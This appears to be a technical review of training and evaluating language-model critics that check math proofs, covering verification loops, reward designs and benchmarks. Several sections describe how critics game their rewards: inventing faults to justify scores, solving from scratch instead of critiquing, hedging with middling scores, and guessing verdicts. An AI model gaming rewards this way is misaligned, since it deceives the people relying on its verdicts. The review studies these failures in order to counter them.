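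The method has four stages. First, a model translates the proof. Next, a critic checks each module of the translation separately. The critic sees the module's premises and the statements of any other modules it uses, which the critic may assume are true. It must also confirm that the proof establishes the premises of each result before using that result. The third stage is calibration, in which another model call reads all the reported errors, decides which are real and serious enough to count, and matches them to places in the original proof. The user can set how strict this stage is. Finally, the system repeats the process and rejects the proof if any run rejects it.

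On Hard2Verify, where solutions averaged about ten modules, the amount of text in each check did not grow with the length of the solution. Barkallah and colleagues expected this to help because models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. They compared the method with direct prompting, in which the same model reads the original proof as a whole:

- On Hard2Verify, the modules did not help GPT-5.4 mini find more wrong steps, but over eight runs it raised 28% fewer false flags per solution.
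- On the research papers in ArxivMathGradingBench, where the modules helped it find more of the known errors, it also reported fewer that matched no label. The advantage held for a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4 on 35 of the papers.
- On FirstProofGradingBench, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the referees' errors in one run, against 54% with direct prompting, a gap of only about three errors. Precision was about the same. With the modules, more runs raised the share found to 71%.

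Barkallah and colleagues also tested the method on Hard2Verify with parts removed. Without the calibration stage's judgement, the method did worse than direct prompting. A model that read the rewritten proof in one call, with no separate module checks, still did better than with the original text. Checking the original steps one at a time, with the full solution in view, took six runs and about 56 calls per solution to find as many wrong steps as direct prompting found in one. Splitting up the work was therefore not enough by itself, and much of the gain came from the rewriting and calibration.

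Rewriting carries its own risk because the translation may differ from the original. For example, a translator might repair the solution by changing the conclusion of Module 2 to "x = 9 satisfies the original equation" and proving it by substitution. The critic would then find nothing wrong. The translator can also introduce an error that the solver never made. The prompt forbids repairs, and a separate check compares each part of the translation with the original and sends unfaithful parts back. Dropping this check made results only slightly worse and reduced the cost by about a quarter. This is somewhat reassuring about average performance, but a silent repair raises no flag, so a user who relies on an approval should compare the translation with the original. Unlike Lean, the method gives no guarantee, since a language model does both the translating and the checking.

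### Verify-and-revise loops

A critic can also guide a solver through several drafts. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop in which one model plays every role. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. This second pass matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft. As critic, the model then writes a report that separates critical errors from gaps in justification. An optional review deletes false flags from the report, the solver revises the solution, and the cycle repeats. The loop accepts a solution only after it passes five checks.

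The loop solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. Without the loop, these models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively when each chose the best of its own 32 attempts. Independent evaluators tested the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes later systems of this kind, including Google's agent Aletheia, which has separate parts for writing, checking and revising and also works on research problems.

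The checking method affects how well a loop works. When Huang and colleagues ran a similar loop on the IMO problems with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the model scored 13 of 42 points without a loop, 17 with twelve whole-proof checks per draft, and 22 with progressive checking. The progressive loop also used about 25% fewer tokens than the whole-proof loop. This was one run on six problems, and on one of them both loops scored lower than the model alone.

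### The Cognitive Well

Huang and Yang believed that if the critic missed a critical error, a few more checks would very likely catch it. They had no measurements of the critic, and later evidence suggests otherwise. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of the loop by Luong and colleagues, the creators of IMO-GradingBench, on 30 hard olympiad-style problems. On 28 of them, the loop produced a solution that its own critic gave full marks five times. Most of those solutions were completely wrong, and experts gave the loop a score of 24%.

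Dang and colleagues call this trap the Cognitive Well. The loop settles on a wrong solution that the solver and critic both rate as essentially correct, either missing the fatal flaw or treating it as a minor slip. Revision makes this more likely because each round removes whatever the critic flagged, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones it cannot detect.

In one case researchers studied, the solver's solution to a problem about functions said that the last step was unproved, but the critic passed it five times in a row. In 20 new checks, the critic accepted the solution 6 times, and it never accepted a version with that statement removed. The researchers concluded that the statement led the critic to check whether the partial results were true without taking into account that the problem remained unsolved. At a 30% acceptance rate, the probability of five passes in a row is about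 1 in 400, but a loop that keeps producing and rechecking drafts has many chances to get such a streak.

When a proof stalls, Dang and colleagues extract the claims it depends on and remove them from their context. Fresh copies of the solver then try to prove each claim and its negation. If the negation turns out to be true, the solver has a reason to abandon the approach. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this system scored 55% on the 30 problems, compared with 34.3% for a version that skipped the extraction but could use as many tokens as the full system used on its hardest problem.

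There is less evidence that the surrounding proof misleads the model. In a test of 73 extracted claims, the system settled 30 in isolation and 25 when it could also see the original problem and earlier drafts. Dang and colleagues stress that the system failed to settle 20 of the 30 once it had the context, but the totals imply that it settled 15 other claims only with the context. Chance could easily explain the difference between 30 and 25.

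### Choosing the number of checks

The right number of checks depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the share of proofs that are flawed, M the cost of missing a flaw and F the cost of a false rejection. If computing costs are negligible and checks are independent, one more check after the first n is worthwhile when

p × M × q(1 − q)ⁿ > (1 − p) × F × f(1 − f)ⁿ

The left side is the expected saving from flaws that the next check would be the first to catch. The right side is the expected cost of the correct proofs that it would be the first to reject. With the earlier rates of 40% and 5%, the best number of checks is:

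| Flawed proofs | Relative costs | Best number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A false rejection costs four times as much as a miss | 2 |
| 50% | Equal | 5 |
| 50% | A miss costs ten times as much as a false rejection | 10 |
| 10% | A miss costs ten times as much as a false rejection | 5 |
| 10% | Equal | 0 |

In the last case, even one check does more harm than good, because correct proofs are so common that false rejections outweigh the flaws it catches.

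In a verify-and-revise loop, a false rejection usually just adds another round, but a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof. Dang and colleagues compared two versions of their critic on human-graded solutions. The stricter one passed 17% of the poor solutions and rejected 26% of the good ones. The other, which could see three earlier attempts at the problem, passed 27% of the poor solutions and rejected 9% of the good ones. This version agreed better with human graders, but the stricter one worked better in the loop. False rejections matter more when a busy mathematician must work out whether each complaint is real. Confirming each flag first, as OSVerify does, makes extra checks more practical.

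The formula is only a starting point, because real checks overlap in the errors they catch. A user can run the critic ten times on a few dozen proofs with known errors and a few dozen correct ones, then count how many new catches and new false rejections each run adds. If the later runs catch nothing new, the critic probably cannot detect the remaining errors with the proof in this form, and the next check should use smaller parts, a rewritten proof or a different model.

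## Training critics on problems with known answers

Repeated checks add little when a critic always misses a certain kind of error. Training can change which errors it detects, but this requires a way to score its critiques. When a problem has a known answer, a short program can do much of the scoring.

Most of the methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for the same input, and a program gives each one a numerical reward. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

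### Three rewards

Let z be 1 if a solution's final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. The critic's verdict v is 1 if it passes the solution and 0 if it rejects it. The simplest reward compares the two:

verdict reward = 1 if v = z, otherwise 0

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses this reward, which needs no step labels but gives full credit to any critique with the right verdict, even one that names the wrong step or gives no reason.

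The second reward compares the step k that the critic names with the labelled first error k*, where either can be "none":

step reward = 1 if k = k*, otherwise 0

The step-level label can come from a person or from Monte Carlo sampling. A critic rewarded for matching it is less likely to succeed by luck, but the reward doesn't depend on the critic's explanation, and any mistake in the labels makes the reward wrong too.

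For the third, a solver revises the solution with the critique in view:

revision reward = 1 if the revised solution reaches the known answer, otherwise 0

Here the content of the critique can make a difference, but a correct critique receives no reward if the solver cannot carry out the repair. A useless one receives full reward if the answer was already right and the solver leaves it alone. *ReCrit* (2026) therefore bases the reward on the transition between the two solutions. It distinguishes correcting a wrong answer from keeping a right one, and abandoning a right answer from failing a problem that was too hard.

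Developers can also reward a critic for both a correct verdict and a successful revision, as in *RefCritic* (2025). That critic learned to locate errors in ProcessBench solutions without step labels.

### What a critique of step 4 earns

In the square-root solution, step 4 is false but the final answer, 9, is right. The table shows the reward each of three critiques of this solution would receive.

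| Critique | Verdict reward | Step reward, Monte Carlo label | Step reward, human label | Revision reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 is false, because x = 2 fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 is false (a false flag) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Probably 1 |
| No error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sound critique gets a higher reward than the approval only under the human label. Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of this solution and two catch the error in step 4. Under the verdict reward, the six approvals earn 1 each and the average is 0.75, so the update makes approval more likely and the two sound critiques less likely. If the problem asked for the smallest solution, the answer would be wrong and the sound critique would earn 1, but the critique that wrongly flags step 1 would also earn 1.

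Such cases are common enough to matter, especially on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* adds that a model can learn to exploit a systematic error in its reward but not a random one. The error here is systematic, because a critic that solves the problem, compares answers and ignores the steps will earn the verdict reward whenever its own answer is right.

Asking the critic for a verdict on only the final answer removes the penalty. Under the prompt in *Critique to Verify* (2025), the critic must analyze every step and then write "True" if the boxed final answer is correct. It could therefore report the false step 4 and still end with "True". But it would earn nothing extra for finding the error, and its verdict would not assess the argument.

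### DeepCritic

Yang and colleagues built DeepCritic on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and trained it with the step reward. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce critiques that a model already sometimes writes, and this model mostly restated the solver's steps, so the first stage of training taught it to write longer critiques.

The training examples came from the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which critiqued each step of solutions from PRM800K and then reconsidered the step in a second critique. It made 16 attempts at each second critique, and the researchers chose one at random from those that agreed with the human label. The second critiques in the final data caught errors that the first had missed and withdrew 738 false flags among about 23,700 correct steps. The large model then merged the two critiques of each step into one, adding linking phrases so that it read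 as a single line of thought. The small model learned to imitate about 4,500 of these critiques.

This filter does not test whether the reason given for a verdict is right. A verdict on one step is a yes-or-no judgement, so at least one of 16 attempts will often match the label by luck.

In the second stage, the critic received a reward of 1 if it identified the step labelled as the first error or correctly reported no error, and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues trained one version on 40,700 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K and another on 14,200 automatically labelled ones. For the automatic set, small Qwen models generated several solutions to each problem, and the researchers dropped problems where all the solutions were right or all were wrong. They labelled a step as the first error only if every continuation from that step and from all later steps failed, while more than half of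 those from each earlier step succeeded. They dropped wrong solutions with no such step.

They knew that a solution can reach the right answer despite a wrong step, so they kept a right-answer solution as error-free only if more than half of the continuations from each step also reached that answer. The square-root solution would pass that test, so a critic trained on the data would learn to approve it.

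The table gives balanced F1 for finding the first error. The last column averages the scores on the PRM800K test, the four ProcessBench sets and MR-GSM8K, a set of solutions to grade-school math problems.

| Critic | PRM800K test | ProcessBench | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 25.6% | 32.7% | 34.1% |
| After imitating 4,500 critiques | 48.0% | 52.4% | 54.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning, automatic labels | 55.9% | 61.9% | 63.5% |
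| Or reinforcement learning, human labels | 60.1% | 66.3% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.4% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 45.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |

Imitation added 20 points, and reinforcement learning added another 9 to 13. Human labels gave a score 3.6 points higher than automatic ones, but there were nearly three times as many human labels, so the comparison does not separate quality from quantity. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the second look, the most distinctive part of the design. A majority vote over eight critiques raised the best version to 70.5%. GenPRM, a model of the same size, still did better on ProcessBench with a single judgement, as did Claude models from 2026 with no special training as critics.

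DeepCritic's critiques also helped solvers. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revised the solutions the critic had rejected, its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 74.0% to 77.2%. Critiques by the untrained model lowered it to 72.2%. The larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct improved from 77.0% to 82.0% with the small critic's critiques.

The step reward checks whether a critique names the step labeled as the error, but not whether its objection is correct, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution uses x for the first integer, so 4x + 12 = y², and concludes in step 2 that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. DeepCritic's critique names step 2, which Yang and colleagues present as the error, and objects that y only has to be even. The objection is wrong because it overlooks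 that x is even. Writing y = 2k gives x = k² − 3, so k must be odd, and then both y − 2 and y + 2 are divisible by 4. The solution arguably fails to justify the claim, but the critique calls a true claim false. It would still earn the full step reward because it names step 2.

### SCRIT

SCRIT, by Tang and colleagues, trains a model on its own critiques without reinforcement learning. The model writes critiques with the help of a reference solution, a filter removes the bad ones, and the model then learns to write the remaining critiques without the reference.

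The researchers started from 452,000 problems with known answers and collected solutions from seven models. They kept problems with at least one right and one wrong answer, which left 665,000 solutions. To critique each solution, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct first analysed a randomly chosen solution to the same problem that had the right answer. It then checked the original solution's steps up to the first error, gave a verdict and wrote a correction. The same model then judged the correction, and the researchers kept the critique only if the model found no error in the correction. They kept 51% of critiques overall, 92% on grade-school problems from GSM8K and 27% on olympiad problems.

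After training on 170,000 of these critiques, split evenly between solutions with right and wrong answers, the model no longer needed a reference. Its average score for locating errors rose from 37.8% to 45.0%, compared with 58.9% for OpenAI's o1-mini. This measure is stricter than the usual balanced F1 because it also requires a successful correction. On a set containing only wrong solutions, the share it corrected rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. On its own solutions, accuracy after critique and correction rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%.

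Tang and colleagues compared three ways of writing training critiques for the same solutions. Training on critiques written with a reference brought the score for locating errors to 45.1%, while training on those written without one levelled off at 38.7%. In the third method, the model planted errors in correct solutions and then criticised them. Training on these critiques lowered the share of solutions that were right after correction to 49.0%, from 53.0% for the untrained model. The planted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips or confused variables.

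Removing the filter in a smaller run with 10,000 critiques lowered the score for locating errors from 40.2% to 37.2%. Without it, more of the critiques in the data approved every step and then rejected the answer. The filter relies on the model's own judgement, so it will keep any correction whose flaw the model fails to detect. A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee that a reference solution's steps are correct, so the square-root solution could serve as a reference despite its false step.

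### Self-Play Critic

Planted errors work better when they are tested for how damaging and how well hidden they are. In Self-Play Critic (SPC; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the generator, rewrites a correct step to contain an error, and another copy, the critic, judges the step. If the critic catches the error, it earns +1 and the generator earns −1; if it misses the error, the rewards are reversed.

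To test whether the altered step is wrong, a solver continues the solution several times from that step and several times from the original. The pair enters the game only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step and none from the altered step reach the known answer. The generator also loses if its change does not make the solver fail. Without this penalty, the share of its changes that made the solver fail fell from 25.4% to 12.1%.

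| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 62.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| Before the game | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% |
| After one round | 76.8% | 72.8% | 58.8% |
| After two rounds | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% |

These figures are not comparable with DeepCritic's. Chen and colleagues tested equal numbers of right and wrong steps, hid everything after each step, and averaged the share of right steps accepted and wrong steps caught, so guessing would score 50%. On DeltaBench, the set of long reasoning traces, the critic's average rose during the game only because it accepted more of the right steps (68.2%, up from 45.9%). It caught fewer of the wrong ones (52.8%, down from 64.0%).

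The generator and critic also had to be well matched. After the first round, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and a second round of training on those games lowered the ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The new generator fooled the old critic 32.5% of the time, and training on games between those two instead gave a score of 77.7%.

Chen and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid labelling steps by hand, but before the game began they trained both models for their roles on PRM800K, whose steps are labelled by hand. The game also doesn't count a mistake as a valid error if a solver still reaches the right answer from it, as with step 4, so it doesn't train the critic to catch such mistakes.

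### RISE and later methods

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to solve problems and check its own solutions. In each round of the method, called RISE, the model writes solutions and a program gives each one a score of 1 if the answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong and −1 if it is not in the required box. The model then critiques a sample of those solutions and predicts their scores. A critique receives a reward if its predicted score exactly matches the program's. The solutions and critiques are then used together in the same update to the model.

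The table compares RISE with models trained only to solve problems, using scores averaged over five problem sets. The last column shows the score the RISE model would get by rejecting all its own solutions, assuming it had put every wrong answer in a box.

| Model size | Solving, without and with RISE | Judging its own solutions, without and with RISE | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0%, 24.4% | 26.8%, 74.5% | 75.6% |
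| 3 billion | 32.5%, 33.5% | 35.8%, 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 41.7%, 42.9% | 46.6%, 69.2% | 57.1% |

The gains in judging appear large, but on the 2024 AIME competition the smallest model would have done better by rejecting every solution. It solved 2.9% of the problems and judged 85.0% of its solutions correctly, whereas rejecting them all would have been right 97.1% of the time. The model did learn something, since on the MATH problems it solved 54.6% and judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly, which it could not have done by giving every solution the same verdict. Reporting separately how often the models accept correct solutions and how often they catch wrong ones would show how much of the remaining gain is real.

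RISE works best when the model learns to judge its own current solutions. When Liu and colleagues replaced these with a fixed set written by another model, the trained model still solved problems about as well but judged solutions much less accurately.

In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) try to reward the content of a critique as well as its verdict. They first had a model critique its own solutions and trained it on the critiques that agreed with the known answers. They then used reinforcement learning, with a stronger model such as GPT-4o scoring each piece of reasoning from 0 to 10. They instructed the stronger model to penalise invented errors most heavily and to favour reflections that located a fault precisely, proposed a repair and did real checking. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, accuracy on the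 2024 AIME rose from 55.6% to 60.2% after the first stage and 63.1% after the second. Training instead on an equal number of the model's own correct solutions gave 57.9%, so practice at criticism seems to have helped with solving too.

These results don't show whether the model is better at finding errors. Wang and colleagues measure reflection by counting words such as "wait" and reporting the share that occur in right answers, but that share tends to rise whenever accuracy does. A judge that evaluates the critic's reasons can also be wrong about them, and the critic may learn to write whatever the judge scores highly.

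### Earning the reward without finding the error

A critic can reach the right verdict by guessing. Few solutions in PRM800K end correctly, so a critic that rejected everything would earn about 86% of the verdict rewards on a random sample. A critic can also reach the right verdict through incoherent reasoning. In an example from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a solver answered 54 to a counting problem whose answer was 48. An untrained critic rejected the solution but then wrote that the solver's logic was correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers judged that 30% to 75% of the correct rejections by a pair of weak Qwen models were lucky, because the models had not done the work to justify them.

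Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, measured how often a critique with the right verdict is still poor. Graduate students read critiques by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for 100 competition problems. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but about a third of those critiques were of low quality. Some of these may have been sound, however, because the graders were told to count a critique as poor if it reported an error in one step of a solution with the right answer but still called the solution correct, as a good critique of the square-root solution would.

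RealCritic scores a critique by the correction that follows it. A model could exploit this by ignoring the solution it was given and solving the problem from scratch. To prevent this, the researchers prompt the model to critique first. They also designed a check in which another model looks for two violations: solving the problem before critiquing the solution, and pointing out an error but then avoiding it with an unrelated solution. They left this check out of the standard procedure because human reviewers found that 98 of 100 critiques followed the required format.

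A model can follow the critique format without its critique improving the answer. Half of the supplied solutions were correct, so leaving them all unchanged would score 50%. Solving from scratch is an equally useful baseline, and four of the six models scored higher that way. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct averaged 64.0% when it solved the problems directly and 57.2% when it critiqued and corrected other models' solutions. A critic trained on such corrections could raise its reward by paying less attention to the solution it was given.

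The same problem can distort comparisons between critics. A small model distilled from DeepSeek R1 seemed to help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than DeepCritic did, raising its accuracy to 80.0%, compared with 77.2%. But the small model's critiques often contained the answer, so Yang and colleagues reported its results separately.

*V₁* (2026) describes two more shortcuts that arise when one model is trained as both solver and checker. The checker can give every solution a middling score so that it is never badly wrong. To prevent this, training rewards the checker only when its score is within 0.2 of the correct score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The solver can also produce obviously bad solutions that are easy to reject, so the checker trains only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution.

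### Choosing the training data

Human step labels are the best source when they exist, because only they reward a critic for correctly finding a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found step annotations particularly important for locating errors, and a scorer trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low balanced F1. Automatic labels still improved DeepCritic's score by nine points, so they are worth using when there is no money to pay annotators. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) partly corrects such labels by having a model relabel a step as wrong if the continuation had to correct a flaw in it. This would not catch step 4, since a solver can pick 9 without correcting the false claim. A trainer who relies on answers could have people read a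 sample of the solutions with right answers and relabel or drop those with a wrong step.

The balance of right and wrong solutions in the training data affects how much reward a critic can get by always giving the same verdict. With equal numbers, it gets half of the verdict rewards. In SCRIT's smaller runs, training on equal numbers gave a score of 40.2% for locating errors. The score fell to 38.1% when three quarters of the solutions were right and rose to 41.0% when three quarters were wrong. That 0.8-point gain is too small to show that mostly wrong solutions work better, and they may lead the critic to report more errors that don't exist, so an even split is a reasonable starting point.

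A critic learns nothing from a solution if all its attempts to judge it earn the same reward, because no attempt is then better or worse than average. The most useful solutions are those the critic judges correctly only some of the time, and these change as it improves. SCRIT did better when trained on easier problems, on which the seven solvers gave fewer different answers, than on harder ones (42.3% against 38.1%). This may be due more to the critiques than to the problems, because the model that wrote them was less reliable on hard material. In the full dataset, SCRIT's filter discarded almost three quarters of the critiques of olympiad solutions, so the critic got the least practice where critics make the most mistakes.

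## Training critics on proofs that have no final answer to check

The rewards in the previous section depend on a known final answer, which a proof does not have. Its label has to come from an expert, other models or a formal proof checker. Even a correct label tests only part of a critique. If an expert and the critic both score a proof 0, the critic may have based its score on an error that isn't in the proof.

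### The critic in DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek worked on both problems for DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from November 2025 that writes proofs and checks them. They collected 17,503 problems from contests on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Left to itself it wrote short, error-prone ones, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a sample:

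- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

A citation does not count as an argument under these rules, so a proof that relies on a published result must prove that result too.

The critic sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and gives its own score. At first, its reward depended only on the score:

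score reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

A critic could earn full marks under this rule by guessing the score and making up the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. Experts rated a set of critiques, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict the ratings. A critique gets 0 if all its reported faults are invented. It gets 0.5 if only some are, or if its score does not fit the faults it found, and otherwise 1. The critic's reward became

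reward = score reward × meta-verifier's rating

A critique also has to follow the required format to earn anything.

Suppose an expert gives a score of 0.5 to the square-root solution, in which step 4 is false but easy to repair. The table shows what four critiques would earn if the meta-verifier rated them correctly.

| Critique | Critic's score | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Combined reward |
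|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 is false, because x = 2 fails | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 is false (invented) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 1 and 4 are both false | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No error | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The honest critique receives a reward of (1 − |0.5 − 0.5|) × 1 = 1, and the critique that invents a fault receives (1 − |0.5 − 0.5|) × 0 = 0. Under the score reward alone, both would have received 1.

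The last row follows from the rules, under which the meta-verifier treats a critique that reports no faults as reasonable even when the proof has obvious errors. Meta-verification therefore guards only against false flags. Only the score reward penalizes missed errors, and it is lenient about minor ones. Here, approving the solution earns as much as finding the real error and adding a false one.

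On proofs set aside for validation, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. The critic could already predict the scores, but had apparently been citing nonexistent faults to justify them. The true improvement may be smaller, because the ratings came from the meta-verifier and the critic was trained to get high ratings from it.

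### Labels without an expert for every proof

As a prover improves, its errors become harder to spot and experts take longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in four steps:

1. The critic writes n separate critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier judges each critique that reports a fault m times. The critique is valid if a majority of those judgements confirm its findings.
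3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to an expert.

Like pessimistic verification, the method uses many critiques to find errors that a single critique would miss. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no agreement rate. If all n critiques miss an error, the proof is labelled 1, and the next version of the critic learns to accept it.

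To label proofs for *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek R1 judge each proof three times and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge it once each. They kept only proofs on which all five verdicts matched. They then audited the labels in batches, each containing proofs from one source, written by one model with one kind of prompt. If people disagreed with the labels too often in a sample, the researchers dropped the whole batch. Of 30 batches, 18 survived, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The final set had 20,904 examples and took under 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 for full manual labelling. However, requiring unanimity removes the proofs that models find hard to judge.

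Yang and colleagues rewarded the critic only for reaching the right verdict, and training sometimes collapsed. The critic began to repeat phrases, interrupt itself or give a verdict with hardly any argument. Such critiques still earned a reward when the verdict was right, so they became more common, often ruining the model within five to ten further updates. The researchers had another model check each critique for these symptoms and withhold the reward if it found any. With this filter and a change to how the training weighted long and short critiques, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter critic on 238 proofs rose from 72.5% to 82.4%, compared with 74.6% for GPT-5-mini. The filter checks fluency but not the mathematics, so a well-written critique with an invented fault would still pass.

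Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label proof steps. A Claude model wrote each step twice, once as an ordinary sentence and once in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version worked. Lean then checked the steps in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as wrong. Lean can reject sound mathematics because of a coding mistake, so a second model call classified each failure and could try once to repair the code. The researchers removed every proof whose first failure seemed to come from the use of Lean, since a model had judged at least 77% of the steps in each category of such failures to be sound. That left 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The earlier audit of 60 supposed mathematical errors suggests that some labels are still wrong.

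They used the ordinary-language half of this data to train Qwen3-4B with the reward

reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of wrong steps flagged) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right

Suppose the last two of six steps are wrong and the critic flags only the sixth. Its reward is 0.7 × (1 × ½) + 0.3 = 0.65. Because the shares are multiplied, a critic that gives every step of such a proof the same label gets no step reward. As with the other step rewards, the critic's explanation does not affect the result.

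With equal numbers of training updates, this critic beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels by 9.7 points on Hard2Verify and 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench, but scored 8.1 points lower on ProcessBench. PRM800K's solutions resemble those in ProcessBench, so, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge, the gains on the other two benchmarks may come from training on proofs as much as from Lean's labels. The critic is still weak in practice, since when it chose among 16 olympiad proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, against 32.4% for a random choice.

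### What each addition does to a critic

Kong and colleagues, who built VerifierBench, trained their own checker for university-level proofs and measured its performance after each change. They started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B and about 2,000 expert annotations. The reward was gpt-oss-120b's rating of each critique, as in VerifierBench's scoring. Because gpt-oss-120b has access to the expert's analysis, it has an easier task than DeepSeek's meta-verifier and can penalise missed errors as well as invented ones.

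Most of the proofs the experts annotated were difficult, and many were wrong. To supply more correct examples, the researchers gave the experts' corrections to the models that had written the flawed proofs and asked them to repair the proofs. They kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that passed a check by strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5. Finally, they used pessimistic verification with eight passes per proof.

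The table gives results on 94 held-out proofs, based only on the verdict. The two rewards are alternatives, and each later row adds something to the version trained on verdicts and reasons.

| Checker | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward for the verdict and reason | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
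| + more expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4% |
| + repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1% |
| + eight passes | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6% |

Rewarding the verdict made the critic stricter, so it caught more flawed proofs but also rejected more correct ones. Rewarding the reason as well raised the share of flawed proofs it caught by another five points without making it reject more correct ones, although with so few proofs this gain could be chance. Training on the extra annotations then made the critic reject too many proofs, because most of the added proofs were wrong, and its balanced F1 fell.

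The repaired proofs made the largest difference, raising the acceptance rate by almost 25 points and lowering the catch rate by less than three. They may be especially useful because each one resembles its flawed original, so the critic cannot tell the two apart by topic or style. But the models that approved the repairs miss many errors, so some of the "correct" examples are probably flawed.

With eight passes, the critic then caught eight percentage points more of the flawed proofs and accepted only two points fewer of the correct ones. If the passes had been independent, it would have accepted only about 19% of correct proofs, so this critic, like GPT-5-mini, mostly rejects the same correct proofs each time.

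Even with a single pass, the trained critic beats GPT-5.5-xhigh by 8.5 points. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because it was trained on proofs for problems from the companion set ProverBench, and at least 31 of those problems also appear in the test set, VerifierBench. The critic may have been trained on other attempts at some of the test problems.

### Training on planted errors

Another way to get labels is to start from a correct proof and damage it by a known amount. Ospanov and colleagues did this by hand for their grading benchmark, then automated the process with TROJAN (October 2026). TROJAN gives Claude Opus 4.6 a problem, a reference solution, a marking scheme and a target score for each part of the scheme. The model copies or paraphrases the parts that should earn full marks and plants errors in the others. It then critiques and revises the proof for at most five rounds,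 stopping once it has judged twice in a row that the errors fit the target. Two experts audited 50 of the resulting proofs, and their grades were within one point of the target, on a scale from 0 to 7, for 83% of them.

The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models to imitate the planted grades and explanations. The table shows agreement with the assigned grades on TROJAN proofs, measured by weighted kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement.

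| Model | With reference and marking scheme, before and after | With neither, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02, 0.35 | 0.06, 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36, 0.47 | −0.11, 0.06 |

Training helped when the grader had a correct proof for comparison, but without one, agreement stayed close to chance. Training did reduce the 27-billion-parameter model's average harshness from 3.4 points to almost zero, but the model seems to have learned what a typical grade is without learning which proofs deserve it. The models also ran without their reasoning phase, which may have limited them.

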